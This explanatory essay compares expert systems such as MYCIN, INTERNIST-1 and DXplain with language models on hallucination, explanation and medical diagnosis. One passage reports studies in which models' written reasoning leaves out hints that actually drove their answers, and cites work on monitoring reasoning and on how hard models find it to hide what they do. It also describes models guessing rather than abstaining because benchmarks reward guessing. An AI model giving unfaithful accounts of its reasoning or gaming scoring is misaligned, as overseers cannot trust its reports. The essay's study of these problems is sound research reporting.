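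The second part of the explanation covers later training, which has not taught models to abstain more often because most tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, so a guess can only help. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine used all-or-nothing grading and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake loses three points. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60 per cent it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

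### How often recent models guess

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested their explanation on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. They compared ordinary answers with those produced using a simple check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the scores reported with and without a one-point penalty for mistakes, so they may be off by about a point because of rounding.

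| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's mistakes but lowered its accuracy by seven points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. This supports the argument about grading. The variation in the models' answers also shows that they had some information about their uncertainty, but a single answer often did not reflect it. The invented biographies showed a similar gap between what a model has stored and what it can use.

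Stating the scoring rule in the question made the models abstain more, but still too rarely. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that when the penalty for a mistake was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. Changing the instructions is therefore not enough for existing models. It is still a prediction that changing the tests would lead developers to train better-calibrated ones.

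*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions, telling them to answer only when confident. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, each getting 39 per cent right. On the remaining questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 81 per cent of the time and Grok 4 did so 64 per cent of the time, instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16 per cent right but gave wrong answers to just 26 per cent of the rest, so recognising the limits of one's knowledge is apparently a separate ability from having a lot of it. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

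*KGHaluBench* (2026) found the same separation in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each gave an accurate account of the subject 38.8 per cent of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30 per cent of the questions and Gemma on 58.7 per cent, because Llama abstained more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, however, declined to answer about half the questions in this test, and a physician would soon stop consulting a system that abstained so often. In medicine, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that models withheld unreliable answers more often when the question offered abstention as an option, and that offering this option made more difference than altering the questions alone.

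All the models named here appeared before 2026, so these rates may be too high for the newest ones. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

### What MYCIN's explanations contained

MYCIN could also explain its reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, describes how. During a consultation, the program kept a "history tree" of its goals, the rules it had tried for each goal, and the reason for each failure. A physician could type WHY or HOW to see part of this record.

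In one consultation, MYCIN prompted a physician to enter whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. The program displayed its current goal, which was to find the organism's category. It also listed three facts it had already established, including that the organism was rod-shaped, and printed rule 37, which would use the answer. A second WHY produced the next goal up, which was to identify the organism, and the rule that connected its identity to its category. The HOW command showed how MYCIN had established a fact. When the physician used it for the result of a laboratory stain, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

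It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it cited a rule that required a round organism and reported that this one was rod-shaped.

These were *faithful explanations*, meaning that they reported the process that actually produced the answer. MYCIN printed translations of the same rules that the engine had run. But the explanation program did not read the engine's code. Its programmers had written their own knowledge of how the engine worked into it, so its explanations could have become wrong if someone had changed the engine without updating the explanation program.

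A user who kept asking WHY was shown increasingly general goals, but never the medical reason for a rule. Someone who questioned the tetracycline rule would not have learned about the drug's effect on teeth. For the cholera patient, HOW would have shown accurately how the program got from the organism to the drug, but readers would have noticed the missing fluids only if they already knew that cholera patients need them.

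### Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

A language model can easily supply what MYCIN left out, including the reason for the tetracycline rule. But it generates an explanation the same way it generates any other answer, and the explanation can be medically correct without being the reason for the model's advice.

Researchers test whether a model explains its answers accurately by changing something that should not affect the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent.

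Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so they have more opportunity to reveal such influences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in about 25 per cent of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. In another experiment, they trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to use the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six training set-ups it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

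These results show that written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence, but not that the rest of the reasoning has no effect on the answer. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, however, could compare two people's university subjects only after writing the subjects out, so the written step must have contributed to the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this distinction in a 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, and found that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was hard enough to require written steps.

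Stated reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the task is a long calculation than when it is a quick judgement. A medical recommendation might involve either, and a physician can't tell which from the wording. The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may be quite different for current models.

### Joining a language model to explicit reasoning

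Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two kinds of system, with Cyc providing the explicit reasoning. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy system should have. One is to trace any answer back to its sources and basic assumptions, and another is to have an accurate picture of what it does and doesn't know.

They suggest several ways each system could improve the other. Cyc could reject a language model's false statements, or generate millions of obvious truths to train it on. People rarely write such truths down, for example that everyone believes cats can breathe, and ChatGPT had given a wrong answer when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes it. The language model could translate ordinary text into Cyc's logical language, which would reduce the hand-coding. Cyc could also draw further conclusions from a conversation and supply a chain of reasons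 for an answer.

Their best example of the last idea comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had a database of patients' genetic mutations and diseases, but the correlations between the two were very noisy. Cyc looked for a causal chain behind each correlation. For example, a mutation might lie next to a gene whose protein sets off a series of reactions that eventually weakens the bones. The chain might also predict that such patients have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check. The correlation alone gives them nothing further to test. The example shows the value of explicit reasons, though Cyc was working with statistical correlations, not a language model.

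Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that it handles language less well than chatbots do. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object on a certain date, the result looked good at first, but it treated the date as the thing that had touched the object. Newer models probably translate better, but Cyc can still check only the translation it receives, so it might approve a false sentence that the model has mistranslated into a true one.

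*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* agrees that language models need explicit reasoning, but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex. This objection is specific to Cyc, and an open system could avoid it.

Cyc's explanation of a language model's answer also does not show how the model reached it. If a model recommends a drug and Cyc then finds a chain of reasons for the recommendation, the chain shows only how Cyc would support it. That may be enough for a physician who wants to know whether the advice is sound, but it is much less useful to someone trying to predict the model's next mistake.

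Common sense also can't catch the errors that Kalai and colleagues consider hardest to avoid. Cyc could reject a claim that someone was born after their own child, but a wrong birthday of 3 July would contradict nothing in its knowledge base. A reliable record of birthdays would be more useful.

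## Both kinds of system on the same task: medical diagnosis

Researchers began using difficult diagnostic cases to judge medical computing systems more than 65 years ago (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, 2026). They have since tested both expert systems and language models on such cases, some from the same series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the studies report only how often a system was right, although two systems with the same score may have got different cases wrong for different reasons.

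### MYCIN against Stanford's specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested treatment rather than diagnosis alone. MYCIN had to choose drugs for patients with infectious meningitis before the laboratory identified the organism. A physician who did not know how the program worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infection. Five specialists from Stanford's faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same written summaries that the researchers used for MYCIN. Together with MYCIN's choice and the treatment the patient had actually received, this gave ten prescriptions for each case.

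Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which they saw in random order and in a standard format. The specialists did not know that a program had written any of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
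| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 | 0–1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings to the best Stanford specialist's 50, so it is safer to conclude that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The hospital's own doctors also covered every organism, but they were less selective than MYCIN and often did so by giving several broad drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they prescribed two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

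In the three cases where a majority of the eight judges did not approve MYCIN's prescription, it had prescribed penicillin. Many of the judges wanted to add a second drug, or use a different pair of drugs, until the laboratory results came back. In one of these cases, four judges had also chosen penicillin, so MYCIN was one vote short of a majority. These disagreements were about caution, which makes them quite different from the cholera prescription.

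But the test was unlikely to produce a cholera prescription, because every patient had a disease in MYCIN's field. It also did not measure whether physicians would use the program or whether patients would do better. The builders had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978.

### INTERNIST-1 and the low potassium

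INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to cover all of internal medicine. It used profiles of more than 500 diseases instead of if-then rules. Each profile listed findings with two numbers, one for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. A disease gained points for the findings it explained and lost points for expected findings that were absent and for findings it left unexplained. When one disease was far enough ahead of its competitors, the program diagnosed it, set aside every finding on its profile, and started again on the remaining findings.

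In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the INTERNIST-1 program on 19 published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, the doctors who had treated the patients got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal got 35. The program proposed 11 wrong diagnoses, compared with 13 for each group of doctors.

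Miller and colleagues classified the program's mistakes. The largest group, with six, came from attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, and also had low blood potassium, which can help bring on encephalopathy. The program's disease profile mixed such predisposing factors with the effects of the disease, so once the program had diagnosed encephalopathy, it treated the low potassium as explained and stopped looking for its cause. A doctor who knew that the low potassium came first would have looked for its cause.

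The potassium case comes close to the evidence that Karp and Wilkins found lacking, because the wrong step can be traced to a missing causal link, but it is not decisive. Other mistakes in the same trial came from omissions and wrong numbers in the profiles, which is ordinary lack of knowledge. Miller and colleagues also proposed a remedy that would have changed both the knowledge and its arrangement, as NEOMYCIN did, by adding the intermediate states of the body that connect a disease to its findings.

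The program also took no account of time, since the user entered all findings as one list regardless of the order in which they appeared. It represented anatomy poorly too. In one patient with pancreatitis, it could not determine whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumour.

Miller and colleagues had gone through 42 cases to find the 19. They rejected the others because the program's knowledge base had no profile for at least one major diagnosis, so the program could not have reached it. They considered such cases an unfair test, which is reasonable if the aim is to find faults in the profiles and the scoring. A doctor using the program could not have excluded patients in this way. The researchers estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, so a patient with three of them had only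 about a 42 per cent chance of having all three covered.

### Four programs in 1994

*Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) compared the commercial programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they thought reasonable for each. The programs gave the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, and none was best on every measure.

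On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of a program's suggestions were relevant, and the programs left out more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant when they saw them. A doctor who could ignore the irrelevant suggestions might well find these additions useful, and the study recommended roughly this use.

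A program can miss a diagnosis because it has no entry for the disease or because it has the entry but ranks it badly. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems*, returned to the same 105 cases and scored separately whether each knowledge base contained the diagnosis. Researchers can't separate these causes as cleanly in language models, because they can't look up whether a network has an entry for a disease.

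### DXplain against two language models

DXplain is still in use. The Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital has maintained it since the 1980s, and it now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 possible findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the March 2024 versions of GPT-4 (in ChatGPT) and Gemini 1.5. The researchers work at the laboratory that makes DXplain, so they had some interest in the result.

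The study used 36 difficult cases based on real patients at three academic centres. The researchers had held the cases for over 20 years and, as far as they could tell, nobody had ever published them, so the cases were unlikely to be in the language models' training data. The researchers had also never used the cases to build DXplain.

The language models received the text of each case. DXplain accepts only its own vocabulary, so three physicians first marked the findings in each case. Two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, then entered every finding that at least two of the physicians had marked. The physicians nearly always agreed about what the findings were, but much less about which ones mattered. All three marked only about 20 per cent of the findings that any of them marked as relevant. Choosing what to enter therefore takes some clinical judgement, so a test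 of an expert system is partly a test of the person who chooses the findings. Entering everything worked better for DXplain when the case included laboratory results.

Each system gave 25 diagnoses in order. The table shows how many of the 36 cases had the correct diagnosis among those given. The DXplain results are from the runs that used all findings.

| | Anywhere, without laboratory results | Anywhere, with them | First five, without | First five, with |
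|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 | 26 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 23 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 | 21 | 10 | 8 |

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant. A general-purpose chatbot came within a few cases of DXplain, which was the product of four decades of specialised work.

The three systems often missed different cases. If a case counts as found when any version of the input produced the diagnosis, DXplain missed 9, GPT-4 missed 12 and Gemini missed 14. DXplain found 7 of the 12 cases that GPT-4 missed and 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed. GPT-4 and Gemini each found 4 of the 9 cases that DXplain missed, including 2 that both found, so all three systems missed the remaining 3.

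DXplain and GPT-4 both failed on 5 cases. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect about 3 shared failures (a quarter of GPT-4's 12). DXplain and Gemini also shared 5 failures, compared with an expected 3.5. Excesses this small could be due to chance, and some cases are hard for anybody, so this is little evidence of a common weakness. The number of cases that both language models missed would help show how much overlap to expect from systems of similar design, but the article gives this only for the cases that DXplain missed.

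Feldman and colleagues could explain why DXplain failed because they could inspect its knowledge base, which contained all 36 diagnoses. Some patients had a rare disease with vague signs such as fever and chills, and DXplain is designed to rank common diseases first when the evidence is weak. One profile lacked a relevant laboratory finding. One patient had a brain haemorrhage but none of the classic signs, and a scan had shown no haemorrhage, which might have misled anyone.

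DXplain missed an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in a patient who had had chest pain for three weeks. It counted the long history too heavily against the diagnosis. The program stored a number reflecting that dissections don't usually last that long, but not the reason, so it had no way to work out how this patient might be an exception. Somebody could correct the number in a minute, though. The study gives no reasons for GPT-4's or Gemini's misses.

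In an earlier test of GPT-4 on the same cases, Rutledge found the right diagnosis among the model's first six in 61 per cent of cases. In the comparison with DXplain, GPT-4 had it among the first five in only 36 per cent, even with laboratory results. Feldman and colleagues cite Rutledge's test and say that the results agree well, but one extra place on the list seems unlikely to account for so large a difference. The request for 25 diagnoses may have changed the order, or the model may have answered differently on another day, which Feldman and colleagues list among the drawbacks of language models.

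Nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models. Four more cases would have put GPT-4 ahead of DXplain, so a current model could easily reverse the ranking, and Feldman and colleagues expected their findings to change. A reversal would matter to a hospital choosing a tool. To learn whether the two kinds of system fail in the same way, researchers would also need to publish which cases the new model missed and check whether those were the rare diseases with vague signs that DXplain also gets wrong.

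### Removing the right answer

Another way to study errors is to alter questions that models normally answer well. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

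| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

With so few questions, each drop is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. Still, the two reasoning models at the top had clearly smaller drops than the bottom three.

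Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the problem should keep its score, because the medicine is the same in both versions, and that a fall suggests pattern matching. But the altered question may be harder even for someone who reasons through it. A student can answer the original by preferring "Reassurance" to the alternatives, while the altered version requires her to be confident that every alternative is wrong, including her second choice. Most students would probably lose some marks too, but the study did not test any.

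Models may also avoid "none of the above" for reasons unrelated to medicine. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* describes a general bias towards choosing a positive answer. When "none of the above" was correct for a bladder image, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it between 9.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's o3 chose it 45.5 per cent of the time without extra help. The models may have misread some of the images, so these figures don't isolate the bias either.

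Researchers could separate the explanations by asking the altered questions without answer options. If a model replied "reassure the patient" but picked a wrong drug when given the list, it would have the medical knowledge but a bad habit in answering multiple-choice questions. If it proposed the wrong drug both with and without the list, its medical knowledge would be at fault.

Expert systems faced a similar difficulty. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 both chose from fixed lists, so for a patient whose disease was not on the list, the correct answer was "none of the other answers". INTERNIST-1 could leave a diagnosis unresolved when no disease scored far enough above the others. But its 1982 trial excluded all patients whose disease was not on its list, so there is no score to compare with GPT-4o's 48.5 per cent.

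The models in Bedi's study are all out of date, and The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* pointed out at the time that the study had left out the newest reasoning models. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (June 2026) suggests that altered questions still cause trouble, though it used a different alteration. It added misleading text to medical questions, including false statements that looked authoritative or read like rules. With the more focused kind of misleading text, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.5 to 29.9 per cent at its high reasoning setting. The text misled GPT-5.4 about 36 per cent of the time at medium reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 40 per cent of the time. More reasoning helped those two a little and made Gemini slightly worse.

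The two designs fail differently when a user enters a false medical rule. A false laboratory result would have misled MYCIN, but a false rule typed during a consultation could not have. A language model can use a new rule from the prompt, so a false one can mislead it.

### Emergency patients and textbook cases

The best recent result for language models comes from real hospital records. Brodeur and colleagues gave a model the records of 76 emergency patients as they stood at three points, from triage to admission, and asked for likely diagnoses. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that two experienced physicians worked from the same limited information. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one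 very close to it in 67.1 per cent of cases at triage, compared with 50.0 and 55.3 per cent for the two physicians. The gap was widest at triage, when the least information was available.

These were not tidy summaries written for a test, so the study avoids one weakness of every earlier study. But *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, from You Can Know Things, objects that the comparison depends on two physicians, neither an emergency doctor. Gustavo Carneiro adds, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions or manage a patient in real time. Yu and colleagues had compared MYCIN with more doctors, and with doctors in the relevant speciality.

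The results in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) seem at first to contradict the emergency study. The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, presenting each case in stages. The models were best at the final diagnosis and worst at the differential diagnosis, the early list of diseases that might explain the symptoms. They often failed more than 80 per cent of the questions about the differential.

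Much of that figure comes from strict marking, which failed any answer that omitted a correct disease or included an incorrect one. The gap was far smaller on the study's ordinary accuracy measure, where Claude 4.5 Opus scored only five points lower on differential diagnosis than on choosing tests. The researchers also left the optional reasoning settings off and marked the models against an answer key, whereas Brodeur and colleagues compared theirs with physicians. A model can fall well short of a complete list of diseases and still name the right one more often than a busy doctor does.

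Specialist physicians can still do much better than large language models. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on questions that required matching related items. On questions that described a patient, the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. The models evidently had the facts but were worse at applying several of them to one patient.

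### Comparing the mistakes

Researchers have examined only one output in some detail for both kinds of system, the list of possible diagnoses. The 1994 programs and the models in Rao's study both left out diseases that experts wanted included. Their other errors look almost opposite, since the old programs listed many irrelevant diseases, while Rao and colleagues think that language models settle on one answer too early. The scoring methods differ too much to show which kind of system left out more diseases.

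Expert systems and language models might both be biased against rare diseases. DXplain ranks common diseases higher when the evidence is vague. INTERNIST-1 did something similar by accident, because it counted related findings, such as the same pigment in the blood and in the urine, as separate evidence for the usual explanation. Language models favour probable answers when solving ciphers, so they might have the same bias in medicine. The clinical studies don't sort the models' missed diagnoses by how common the disease was, although this would be easy to do.

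The potassium mistake is harder to look for in a language model. Miller and colleagues could read the profile and find that it did not separate causes from effects. A language model's written reasoning might get the order right even if the answer did not depend on it, and researchers have only begun to trace diagnoses inside a model. They could instead test the model's behaviour by writing pairs of cases that differ only in whether the potassium fell before the patient became confused or afterwards, as a result of treatment, and asking what to investigate next. INTERNIST-1 would have treated the two patients identically because it could not record the order. A language model would be given the order, and its recommendations would show whether it used that information.

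## Whether a neural network is a decision tree in another form

Nobody can read a language model's weights as Miller and colleagues read INTERNIST-1's disease profiles, but a mathematical result seems to offer a more readable form. Many neural networks can be rewritten, without changing any output, as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each path through a tree is an if-then rule, so the result can look like proof that neural networks are expert systems in another form.

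### Turning a network into rules

The conversion is simplest for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero. A network with one input x and two such units might compute

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

The first unit switches on when x rises above 0, and the second when x rises above 1. A tree can therefore test x against 0 and then against 1, which gives three rules:

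- If x is 0 or less, both units are off and the output is 0.
- If x is above 0 but no more than 1, only the first unit is on and the output is x.
- If x is above 1, both units are on and the output is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x.

Each rule corresponds to a leaf, the end of one path through the tree. Two units have four possible on-off patterns, but the fourth cannot occur because x cannot be above 1 without also being above 0.

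A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off units. Each pattern determines which units pass on their totals and which output zero, so once it is fixed, the network reduces to one linear formula. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) builds the tree by testing the units one at a time, layer by layer. The tests in later layers depend on the earlier answers. In an example from *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019), the second unit's test is whether −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 ≥ 0 if the first unit is off, and whether −3x₂ + 8 ≥ 0 if the first unit is on. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) give similar constructions.

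The tree is a useful explanation of a very small network. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to square numbers, using 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many of its tests were redundant, and removing them left five leaves. One remaining rule gives the output as 3.47x − 2.83 when x is above 1. For x = 2 this gives 4.11, close to the correct answer of 4, but for x = 10 it gives about 32 instead of 100. The boundaries between the rules are also not symmetrical around zero, so the network had not learned that a number and its negative have the same square.

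Another of Aytekin's networks sorted points into two crescent-shaped groups, and some leaves of the tree made from it contained no training examples. The network would still give an answer for a point that fell in one of those leaves, because a tree made from a network has a leaf for every possible input. MYCIN, by contrast, rejected organisms that were not on its list.

### What changes for transformers

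Aytekin extends the result to units with smooth activation functions by treating each curve as infinitely many straight pieces. The tree then has infinitely many branches even for a single unit, which he concedes "might not be a useful result".

Attention in a transformer is smooth too. It gives each position in the text a score, converts the scores into proportions with a function called softmax, and mixes information from all the positions in those proportions. If two positions score 2 and 1, the proportions are about 73 and 27 per cent. The proportions change smoothly with the scores, so attention never switches abruptly from one linear formula to another. It also multiplies the proportions by other quantities that depend on the text, so the result is not piecewise linear.

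Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, avoid this problem by studying a limiting case. Softmax can divide the scores by a number called the temperature before it calculates the proportions. At a temperature of 0.1, the position that scored 2 gets more than 99.99 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, attention takes everything from the highest-scoring position, and distinct regions appear, as they do in a ReLU network. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, also analyse this limit. Su and Liu prove that ordinary softmax approximates the limiting case when one score is far enough ahead of the others, whereas the tree result for ReLU networks was exact.

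A cruder conversion is exact for any language model. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so someone could in principle list every possible prompt with the model's most probable next token. Each entry would be an if-then rule, such as "if the prompt is 'The Space Needle is in', output 'Seattle'". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the prompts of exactly ten tokens would need about 10⁴⁷ rules. Nobody could build such a table, but because every language model has one in principle, we learn little about a model from the fact that some set of rules matches its outputs.

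### Why equal outputs settle little

A decision tree can also be converted into a neural network. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) shows that a three-layer network can reproduce any decision tree, with one unit in its first layer for each test in the tree. *Editable XAI* (2026) uses a conversion of this kind to turn a user-written tree into a network. Any argument that a neural network is an expert system because the two have the same outputs would therefore also imply that the expert system is a neural network.

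Two systems that agree on every case anyone has checked can still work very differently. For example, a person can add numbers below 100 with a table of 10,000 entries, from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, or with the method children learn at school, which needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Both give the same answers for these numbers, but the table has no entry for 345 + 278, while the school method handles it without any new knowledge. A misprint in the table spoils one answer, but a child who thinks that 7 + 8 = 16 gets many sums wrong, and a teacher can fix them all by correcting that one mistake.

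Neural networks reuse their parts in a similar way. Lee and Jaakkola show that M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the leaves share the same weights. Writing out the tree removes this sharing. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units would produce 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion.

In practice, far fewer patterns may occur. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the patterns on two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images. The count was roughly half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for 60 units, and it changed little during training. But for the whole input space, their estimate grows as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, so the total for a network with thousands of inputs could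 still be enormous.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) makes the conversion more practical by keeping only the branches that at least one sample reaches. Monke and colleagues warn that the resulting trees may still be too complex to understand, and that the method may not scale to tasks such as image recognition. The method also has a drawback for studying brittleness, because it leaves out the branches that unfamiliar cases would follow.

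### How a network codes concepts and what it does with them

Expert systems had a separate symbol for each concept, while language models represent concepts as patterns over many shared units. This difference in coding does not determine whether a system uses many narrow tests for special cases or a general procedure that handles a whole class of inputs through the same steps.

Suppose a network has to work out what day it will be a given number of days from now. Its designer can combine either coding with either procedure:

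| | Special-case procedure | General procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **One unit for each day** | 49 more units, one for each pairing of a day with a number from 0 to 6 | Seven units in a ring, which pass a signal on by one place for each day |
| **Each day is a pattern over shared units** | 49 stored links from a pair of patterns to the pattern for the answer | Two units that give a position on a dial, which the network turns by a seventh of a circle for each day |

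All four networks correctly answer that four days after Wednesday is Sunday. The ring and the dial also correctly answer that ten days after Wednesday is Saturday. The network with 49 extra units has no unit for this second question. The network that stores links between patterns may return the answer to whichever stored question has the most similar pattern, and that answer could easily be wrong.

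Whether a model uses distributed representations or a separate unit for each concept therefore does not show whether its knowledge is shallow. The ring, for example, has one unit for each day and still works for any number of days. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) similarly describes distributed representations as a way of implementing production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules, and not as an alternative to them. Researchers have to test a network on inputs outside its training data or change its internal states to learn which procedure it uses.

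### The connectionist case

Connectionists modelled thinking with networks of simple units. In the 1980s three leading connectionists, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, argued that such networks could do things that were difficult for programs built from explicit rules. Their paper *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* gives the example of a child's birthday party at a restaurant. A program might have one description of a typical birthday party and another of a typical restaurant meal, but nothing about the two together. A person who has never been to such a party can still guess who will pay the bill and that the children won't play pin the tail on the donkey. Programs of the time had great difficulty combining their stored descriptions in this way.

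Their model of reading shows how a network might do it. Suppose its input is YEAD, with the second letter partly hidden so that it could be E or F. YEAD is not a word, but it partly matches YEAR, HEAD and several other words stored in the model. These all have E in second place, so the model's output is E. The model behaves as if it were following a rule about which letters go together, although it stores only particular words.

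Distributed representations make a similar kind of generalisation automatic, whereas in MYCIN somebody would have had to write a rule for it. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the weights attached to its pattern for chimpanzees. Its pattern for gorillas overlaps with this one, so the network now also predicts that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, that prediction weakens.

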